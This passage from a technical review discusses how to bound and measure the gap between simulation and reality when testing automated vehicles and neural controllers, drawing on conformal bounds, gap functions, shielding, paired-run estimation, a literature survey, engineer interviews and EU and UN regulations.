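and the brackets mean rounding up. The gap in the next run is then at most δ with a probability of at least 1 − α. For 99% coverage, K = 99 is enough, and δ is the largest gap observed. The reason is simple: if 100 runs come from the same distribution, the last one is equally likely to have any rank, so it has the largest gap only one time in 100.

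The method needs a third as many runs because its guarantee is weaker. The 99% is an average over all the sets of calibration runs testers might have collected. For any particular set of 99 runs, there can be a 37% chance that more than 1% of future runs will exceed the bound, compared with 5% for a set of 299.

Qin and colleagues combine such a bound, δ, with results from simulation. If at least 99% of simulated runs have a margin of at least c, and at least 99% of real runs stay within δ of their simulations, then at least 98% of real runs have a margin of at least c − δ. In a test on a simple computer model of a car, a bound set to cover 95% of runs was 0.78 with 50 pairs of runs, only slightly larger than the 0.71 with 3,000 pairs.

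Random variation can make δ large even if the simulator is perfect. Suppose the closest approach in a test is equally likely to fall anywhere in the same 4-metre range on the track and in the simulator, independently of each other. Qin and colleagues calculate that two such values are within ε of each other with probability 2ε/a − ε²/a², where a is the width of the range. For ε = 1 metre, this is 44%, so most simulated runs would differ from their track runs by more than a metre even though the simulator predicts the failure rate exactly.

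Covering the worst conditions in a range takes far more data than covering a typical mix. Qin and colleagues propose dividing the range into a grid, calibrating at every grid point, and taking the largest bound plus an allowance for the points in between. For the three parameters of the GoMentum test, ten values of each would make 1,000 grid points. At 99 runs per point, that is 99,000 track runs, or almost 4,000 half-days at the GoMentum team's pace. Even then, the 99% coverage would hold only for each setting separately. Qin and colleagues state the result for all settings at once, but their proof doesn't account for the number of settings, and each one adds another chance of exceeding the bound.

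### Gap functions

A single bound δ on the gap between simulator and vehicle has to cover the worst conditions, so it may be needlessly large in all others. Akella and colleagues (2023) used a single bound that holds with a stated probability, and treated the real world as deterministic. More recent methods let the bound vary with the vehicle's state x and the command u.

Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, start with a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator. Let f(x, u) be the model's prediction for the vehicle's state one time step later, and g(x, u) the simulator's result. They train a neural network γ so that, for each component of the state,

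|g(x, u) − f(x, u)| ≤ γ(x, u) + L.

The constant L covers the states and commands between the sampled ones. It depends on how fine the sampling is and how quickly the error and the network's output can change. An engineer can then use the simple model to design a controller that tolerates any disturbance up to this bound.

L makes up most of the total bound in one of their examples, a small wheeled robot in the Gazebo simulator. The network's bound along one axis was at most 0.11 metres at the sampled points, and the published constants give an L of about 0.20 metres. The total of 0.31 metres is about as far as the robot can travel along that axis in one time step. Finer sampling would reduce L, but collecting the data and training the network already took about a day and a half.

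Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, extended the method to simulators with random variation. They took a controller designed with an earlier gap function that ignored randomness and ran it 1,000 times from the same starting point in Gazebo. In 44 runs, the robot collided. Their new function bounds the difference between the model's prediction and the simulator's average result:

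|E[g(x, u, w)] − f(x, u)| ≤ γ(x, u),

where w is the random variation and E the average over it. A controller still has to leave room for individual runs that stray from the average.

They estimate that average by repeating each combination of state and command N times. If the variance is at most M, the chance that the estimate for one combination is off by more than η is at most M/(η²N). If the standard deviation and the tolerance are both 1 centimetre, 100 repeats per combination keep that chance to at most 1%.

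Both gap functions compare a mathematical model with a simulator, and the papers assume that the simulator is close to reality. To measure the remaining gap in the same way, engineers would need to replace the simulator with the real vehicle. Covering the 2025 study's 3-by-3-metre floor at its 1-centimetre resolution would mean starting a real robot from more than 28,000 positions for every command.

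### Why cameras make the gap hard to bound

For the Stanford taxiing replica, the vehicle's motion is the easier part. Suppose the network's estimate of the offset is wrong by a metres and its estimate of the heading by b degrees, where both errors may change over time. With the steering law and the small-angle motion model used earlier, at 5 metres per second and without delay, the true offset p follows

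p″ + 0.44p′ + 0.0646p = −0.0646(a + 0.59b).

After a sudden change, this system overshoots by 0.4%, and the worst possible pattern of errors pushes the aircraft less than 1% farther than a constant error would. An aircraft that starts on the centre line and points along it therefore stays within about 1.01(A + 0.59B) metres of it, where A (in metres) and B (in degrees) are the largest errors the network ever makes. With A = 0.5 and B = 1.5, the limit is 1.4 metres, just within Boeing's requirement.

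The guarantee then depends on showing that the network's errors on real images never exceed A and B. Covering 99% of images isn't enough, because a 30-second run at 20 images a second contains 600 images, and about six of them would fall outside the bound on average. Those six would often come one after another, since neighbouring images show nearly the same view. Testers can avoid this problem by recording only the worst error in each run, but then they need 299 runs instead of 299 images.

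The harder problem is that the errors depend on lighting and surroundings. Even 299 perfect real-world runs in the morning would not test the controller against the afternoon shadow that apparently misled TaxiNet in X-Plane.

Suppose testers find a δ that covers 99% of daytime runs, and 10% of later runs take place at night. If every night run exceeds δ, the coverage falls to 0.9 × 99%, or about 89%. More generally, let κ be the largest difference between the probabilities that any event has under the calibration conditions and under the later ones. Statisticians call this the total variation distance. A conformal bound with coverage 1 − α then still covers at least

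1 − α − κ

of later runs. The formula is simple, but someone has to know κ. For a new kind of weather, finding out how the gap behaves takes real runs in that weather.

The controller can also change the mix of images by steering the vehicle to different places. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in a simulated taxiing task, with a small camera-equipped robot in place of the aircraft. A network classified each image as one of 15 combinations of offset and heading. Conformal prediction then turned each classification into a set of combinations that should contain the true one with a chosen probability. A program called a shield allowed only manoeuvres that were safe for every combination in the set.

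That probability holds only if the images come from the same distribution as the calibration images. Scarbro and colleagues took the calibration images by placing the robot at random on the taxiway, but a shielded robot takes images wherever its permitted manoeuvres lead. They suggest recalibrating repeatedly with images from shielded runs, but leave this and the safety guarantee to future work.

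Guarantees for single images or steps also weaken quickly over a run. If each set contains the truth with a probability of 99.5%, the chance of at least one miss in 30 images can be as high as 15%. Scarbro and colleagues prove that, for a robot with perfect perception, the chance of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, where λ is the risk the shield allows at each step. At the strictest setting they tested, λ = 0.1, this bound reaches 96% after 30 steps. A stricter shield or larger sets can reduce failures, but they more often leave the robot with no permitted manoeuvre.

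### Verified controllers on real robots

Two teams reported physical tests of verified neural controllers in 2026, but neither robot used camera images to control its movements in those tests.

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, trained networks to balance a pole on a moving cart and to fly a quadrotor (a four-rotor drone). The networks received measured positions, angles and speeds, which for the quadrotor came from a motion-capture system in the flight cage. They tested each network in simulation from random starting states until they could say with 99% confidence that it would break a requirement in at most 1% of runs. This takes 459 runs without a failure, by the same calculation as before. They then widened the range of starting states and repeated the process. They compared the networks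 with a linear controller that has a mathematical proof of stability.

On the real cart, the network trained with added noise settled within 1.2 to 1.7 seconds, with or without a large fan blowing on it. The controller with a proven guarantee took more than 18 seconds in five of six tests. On the real quadrotor, that controller failed when the fan was on, while both networks finished the course. The failure doesn't contradict the proof, which applied to a simplified model and didn't account for wind or other differences between that model and the quadrotor.

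Statistical verification in simulation didn't guarantee success elsewhere either. One network verified for the original, smaller range of starting states failed to stabilise the cart and pole, and two quadrotor networks from the same stage failed in a second, more detailed simulator. The networks trained on larger ranges did better, and Curcio and colleagues propose using the size of the verified range to judge whether a controller is ready for deployment. That size may be a useful guide, but they didn't measure a δ between simulation and hardware, so the 1% limit applies only to the simulator.

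*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) divides the controller into two networks. A large network interprets images and written instructions and passes a short list of numbers to a small network, which also receives readings from a simple safety sensor and chooses the action. Only the small network needs to be verified. It must avoid unsafe actions for every possible list of numbers, so the guarantee holds even if the large network misinterprets an image.

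In the physical test, a wheeled robot navigated indoors using a written instruction and 11 LiDAR distances, without camera images. The verification covered 77.1% of the small network's possible inputs and was statistical, giving 97.6% confidence that at most 0.5% of the covered inputs were unsafe. For the remaining inputs, a shield checked each action and replaced unsafe ones. The robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield and five in 18 runs without it. It reached its goal in 11 runs in both cases. If the shield made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about 5% of the time. No collisions in 18 runs is still compatible with a true collision rate as high as 15%.

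A car or aircraft with a camera could use the same design, with a separate sensor to keep it from colliding or leaving the runway. The verification would cover only dangers that this sensor can measure. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that their verification excludes requirements that depend on understanding an image, and they assume the safety sensor is properly calibrated. The design limits the harm a vision network can do but does not show that the network steers correctly.

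### Estimating a real failure rate from paired runs

If no useful δ exists, testers can still use a simulator to estimate the real failure rate more precisely. They draw n sets of conditions at random and run each one both on the vehicle and in the simulator. They then run many more random conditions in the simulator alone. Let Y be the share of real runs that failed, X the share of their simulated partners that failed, and X_all the failure rate across the additional simulations. The estimate is

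p = Y − β(X − X_all).

Suppose 30% of the real runs and 25% of their paired simulations fail, but only 20% of thousands of other simulations do. The paired conditions were probably harder than average, so the estimate of the real failure rate should be lower than 30%. With β = 0.6, the estimate is 30 − 0.6 × (25 − 20) = 27%.

The adjustment doesn't require the simulator to be accurate. For a fixed β, X and X_all have the same expected value, so their difference averages out to zero however wrong the simulator is. A poor simulator merely makes the adjustment less useful. With unlimited simulation, the variance of the estimate is

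(σ_Y² − 2βrσ_Xσ_Y + β²σ_X²) / n,

where σ_X and σ_Y are the standard deviations of the simulated and real outcomes, and r is the correlation between them. The best choice is β = rσ_Y/σ_X, which leaves

σ_Y²(1 − r²) / n.

The variance is therefore multiplied by 1 − r², or by 1 − r²N/(N + n) if testers can run only N additional simulations.

The table applies this to the reconstructed Donkey Car results and to the invented example from the opening section, where 20 of 1,000 conditions fail in simulation and 12 of those 20 also fail on the vehicle.

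| Example | Correlation r | Share of variance left | Paired runs as good as 1,000 real runs alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donkey Car | 0.63 | 60% | 600 |
| Invented, simulator misses 10 failures | 0.56 | 68% | 680 |
| Invented, simulator misses 49 failures | 0.32 | 90% | 900 |

In both versions of the invented example, 60% of the simulated failures are real, but the saving is much smaller when the simulator misses most of the real failures. The Donkey Car figure probably overstates how well the method would work in ordinary driving, because the tests were harsh enough to make most runs fail. Using the simulated safety margin instead of pass or fail may raise the correlation, because the margin also distinguishes near misses from comfortable passes.

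Pairing works with cameras because it uses only whether each run failed. But testers must draw the paired conditions at random instead of choosing simulated failures, and the estimate applies only to the mix of conditions they draw from. Measuring rare failures also still takes many real runs. To estimate a failure rate of 1% with a standard error of a quarter of a percentage point, testers would need about 1,600 real runs without a simulator. With the correlations in the last two rows of the table, they would still need about 1,100 or 1,400.

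## What surveys of research, practice and regulation show

To estimate how often a real vehicle would fail, testers need paired runs in the simulator and on the vehicle under the same conditions. The October 2026 survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues gives an idea of how often researchers collect such evidence. Interviews with test engineers and the new rules for automated vehicles help show whether companies and regulators ask for it.

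### How the survey selected its studies

On 4 May 2026, the team searched Scopus, a database of scientific publications, for English-language papers from 2018 onwards. A paper's title, abstract or keywords had to mention automated driving, either testing or validation, and the relationship between simulation and reality.

| Step | Publications |
|---|---|
| Found by the search | 4,195 |
| Removed for lack of verifiable peer review | 1,009 |
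| Removed as irrelevant | 2,899 |
| Removed as surveys or reviews | 52 |
| Included | 235 |

Three reviewers first coded the same ten pilot studies independently. Their agreement was 0.79, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. That figure covers only some of the coding, and the team already knew the ten studies and had picked them for their variety.

Each reviewer screened a separate part of the last 2,074 papers and consulted the others only about doubtful cases. They included 6.8% of these papers, compared with 7.7% in the previous round, when a second reviewer checked the papers excluded as irrelevant. The rates are similar, so there is no sign that reviewers working alone missed many relevant studies.

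The peer-review filter probably had a larger effect, because it removed 24% of the papers. If those were relevant as often as the rest, the filter excluded about 74 relevant studies. The survey may have missed even more by relying on one database, and it includes few industrial reports. It may also underrepresent unsuccessful methods, since a team whose simulator predicted nothing useful has less reason to publish. The survey covers only road vehicles, so it excludes the taxiing experiments.

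### What the counts mean

| What the study does | Studies | Share of 235 |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to reduce the reality gap | 179 | 76% |
| Compares simulation with reality directly or in matched tests | 132 | 56% |
| Uses a reference with real scene, sensing and control | 55 | 23% |
| Reports at least two of four families of metrics | 61 | 26% |
| Reports a pass/fail or disengagement rate | 8 | 3% |
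| Tests a complete end-to-end driving system | 8 | 3% |
| Reports a public dataset | 7 | 3% |
| Asks whether a small vehicle can stand in for a full-size one | 1 | 0.4% |

(A disengagement is when the automated system stops driving and a person takes over. An end-to-end system uses a network to turn sensor data more or less directly into driving decisions.)

Each of the 132 matched comparisons is one study, whether all of its simulated failures recurred on the vehicle or none did. The GoMentum experiment, with seven test cases, therefore counts as much as the Donkey Car experiment, with 321 pairs of laps. The 56% is the share of studies that made a comparison and does not measure how often simulated results hold.

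The survey also uses "real" more broadly than usual. It counts recorded photographs as real because they show the real world, even if no vehicle moved during the study. Of the 55 studies with a fully real reference, five used only recordings. The other 50 included physical experiments, but these could involve either a vehicle or other hardware, so they were not necessarily all closed-loop drives.

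In another 49 studies, the reference had a real scene and real sensor data but no vehicle control, so it couldn't support a closed-loop comparison. In 89 studies, researchers examined the simulator or test equipment but didn't test any driving function.

The studies also measure the early parts of the control loop more often than the later parts. Sensor data or perception results appear in 107 studies and driving behaviour in 96, but safety outcomes such as collisions appear in only 34. Nine studies used at least three of the four families of metrics, and three of those used all four. Lambertenghi and colleagues could not determine how many studies traced an error in the sensor data through to the test result.

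Many studies try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, but they have not necessarily made simulated tests reliable. Fifteen of the 179 studies do not substantively evaluate their method. Others may show that a method improves on the original simulator, but the remaining error may still be too large for a particular test.

Other researchers can rarely check this, because 80% of the studies report no public code, data or other material. If a study published the results of each pair of runs, anyone could calculate the rates of false alarms and missed failures, even when the paper reported only an average.

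### What test engineers say

In the July 2026 study by Song and colleagues, the nine interviewees each worked for a different company. Three were in China, two in Sweden and one each in Germany, the UK, Japan and Belgium. Five of the companies were vehicle manufacturers. The interviewees had 2 to 12 years of experience with automated driving, and the interviews lasted about an hour on average.

Several of the interviewees' concerns match the experimental findings. Two interviewees described lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour as expensive or difficult to reproduce. Simulated materials and reflections can also differ from real ones. Some companies are interested in Gaussian splatting, which rebuilds scenes from recorded drives, but the interviewees noted that it still has trouble with materials, reflections and objects that change shape.

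One engineer pointed out that the network in the car may differ from the one developers tested. Most of the experiments don't address this problem. Developers often build a network in a framework such as PyTorch and then convert it for the car's less powerful computer. They may store its numbers with less precision (quantization), remove some of its connections (pruning) or train a smaller network to imitate it. The converted network can behave differently, so companies test it in simulation again.

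Converting the network is another possible reason why a simulated failure might not recur on the road. Testers could check for this without a car by running the original and converted networks on the same simulated drives. If only the original fails, there is no reason to attribute the difference to the simulator's images or vehicle model.

The interviewees described using each test environment for different kinds of evidence.

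| Environment | Main use |
|---|---|
| Pure simulation | Large numbers of scenarios, including rare and dangerous ones |
| Simulation connected to real hardware | Delays, communication problems and hardware faults |
| Proving ground | Real sensors and vehicles under controlled conditions |
| Public roads | Situations that the simulation may not contain |

A simulator can be good enough for testing how a system plans its path but unsuitable for testing its perception. Teams also return to simulation when the software or scenarios change, so the order of the tests isn't fixed.

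The companies had no common rule for deciding when they had tested enough. They based the decision on requirements, coverage measures, distance driven and engineering judgement. One interviewee described releasing a system in stages, with a mileage target for each. Another said it was hard to know how much road data would show that a system was mature. Time and budget also limited testing.

Seven of the nine interviewees came through the researchers' existing contacts, and the team didn't observe any tests or inspect company records. The study is useful for identifying problems but can't show how common they are. It also gives no figures for how often simulated failures recur on the companies' vehicles.

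### What EU rules require

Under the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, manufacturers may use simulation to help verify a vehicle's safety concept, particularly in situations that are difficult to stage. They must demonstrate that the simulator is valid for those situations, which includes showing how well its results correlate with physical tests.

Approval can't rest on simulation alone. The approval authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, where they apply to the conditions the vehicle is designed for. These include at least five minutes of lane keeping, a pedestrian target crossing at 5 km/h and a cyclist target crossing at 15 km/h.

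The regulation requires a credibility assessment of the simulator itself. The manufacturer must write a "simulation handbook" that describes the simulator's capabilities, assumptions and limits, and the data behind its models. Engineers must check the code for errors and identify which parameters affect the results most. They then compare simulated and real results using measures such as detection rates, vehicle positions or when braking begins. The authority reviews the documents and may run its own physical tests.

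The regulation doesn't set a threshold for how close the results have to be. The manufacturer chooses one and must justify it for the purpose of the test. The manufacturer must also estimate the uncertainty in the simulated results and add suitable safety margins. As with the margin argument in the previous section, this approach works only with a credible bound on the error, which is particularly hard to obtain for camera images.

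The rules also allow a manufacturer to validate the camera model, the vehicle model, the whole system or some combination, depending on what the simulator is for. Checking the parts separately could miss problems that appear only when they interact, such as late images combined with poor tyre grip.

One requirement is that the validation scenarios be sufficient to show that the simulator performs the same way outside them. This is hard to support with the available evidence. In the 2025 scale-car study, the same simulator gave false alarms on one course and missed failures in another room, so good agreement in a few places is weak evidence of good agreement elsewhere.

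Models with random variation must also allow a run to be repeated exactly. The GoMentum set-up would have had difficulty meeting a similar requirement for the whole system, because its simulations varied even when the settings were identical.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, 2026), an amendment from March 2026, left the credibility assessment unchanged. It added rules for automated valet parking and prepared for manufacturers to sell unlimited numbers of vehicles with this feature, instead of at most 1,500 per vehicle type a year. In some of the new test scenarios, the smallest road user that the system can detect is behind a bend or just after a ramp.

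### The new UN rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as UN Regulation No. 185. The forum also prepared a parallel Global Technical Regulation. Countries put this second regulation into effect through their own regulatory processes, according to the law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

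UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must ensure their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria. A proposed June amendment to the parallel text, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulator. It would also clarify that the detailed rules for confirmatory track tests apply when such tests are conducted or required. This seems less strict than the EU's requirement for a minimum set of witnessed tests.

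The draft calls for manufacturers to compare simulation with reality. Elliot London writes in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* that they must explain any discrepancies. London works for a company that sells simulators, so he has an interest in emphasising their importance. But he acknowledges that the draft sets no accuracy threshold or required level of realism, and calls only for quality to be proportionate to risk. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that earlier UN guidelines recommend that manufacturers compare virtual and physical tests and justify applying the results to other scenarios.

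UN officials are still working out how far simulation could replace physical tests in other vehicle regulations. GlobalAutoRegs lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among the unresolved issues from a workshop on this question.

Driver-assistance systems come under separate rules. UN Regulation No. 171 has one annex on physical tests and another on the credibility of simulators. Consumer safety ratings can be more permissive about cameras. Euro NCAP's *Supporting Protocol Safe Driving Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* allows simulations to assume perfect perception, although the programme also includes physical checks. Such simulations can test braking and steering decisions, but not whether the camera network would miss a pedestrian. In the 2025 scale-car study, giving the LiDAR system the obstacles' true positions removed all its failures on the real car.

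### How research, company needs and rules compare

| Issue | Published research | Companies interviewed | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated sensor data | 107 studies compare sensor data or perception results | Lighting, shadows and materials are hard to reproduce | Validating the sensor model is one of several options |
| Computer timing | Two studies use timing models to reduce the gap | Delays require tests with real hardware | The manufacturer records the simulator's software and hardware set-up |
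| Agreement between passes and failures | Eight studies report pass/fail or disengagement rates | No figures | No required rate |
| Acceptable difference | Depends on the test | No common rule for sufficient testing | The manufacturer sets and justifies a threshold |

Timing is one of the clearest mismatches between simulation and real vehicles. Engineers use real hardware because delays matter, but few of the surveyed studies try to model them. Researchers have studied the mismatch in sensor data extensively, but mostly without showing how much error a particular driving test can tolerate. Companies need that limit to decide when a simulator is good enough, and regulators expect them to work it out themselves.

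The industry standards body ASAM is developing common ways to measure simulation quality, but had not released a standard by October 2026. Common measures would make simulators easier to compare, but the measures would still need testing against real drives to show whether simulators with better scores miss fewer failures.

Approval authorities could collect some of this evidence during the physical tests they already conduct or witness. The manufacturer could submit the simulator's prediction before each test and afterwards repeat the simulation with the vehicle's recorded starting position and timing. Publishing both results would show where the simulator was wrong and whether differences in the set-up explained the error.

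Such tests wouldn't be enough to establish a low missed-failure rate, because there would be too few of them and authorities choose them to cover prescribed situations rather than picking them at random.
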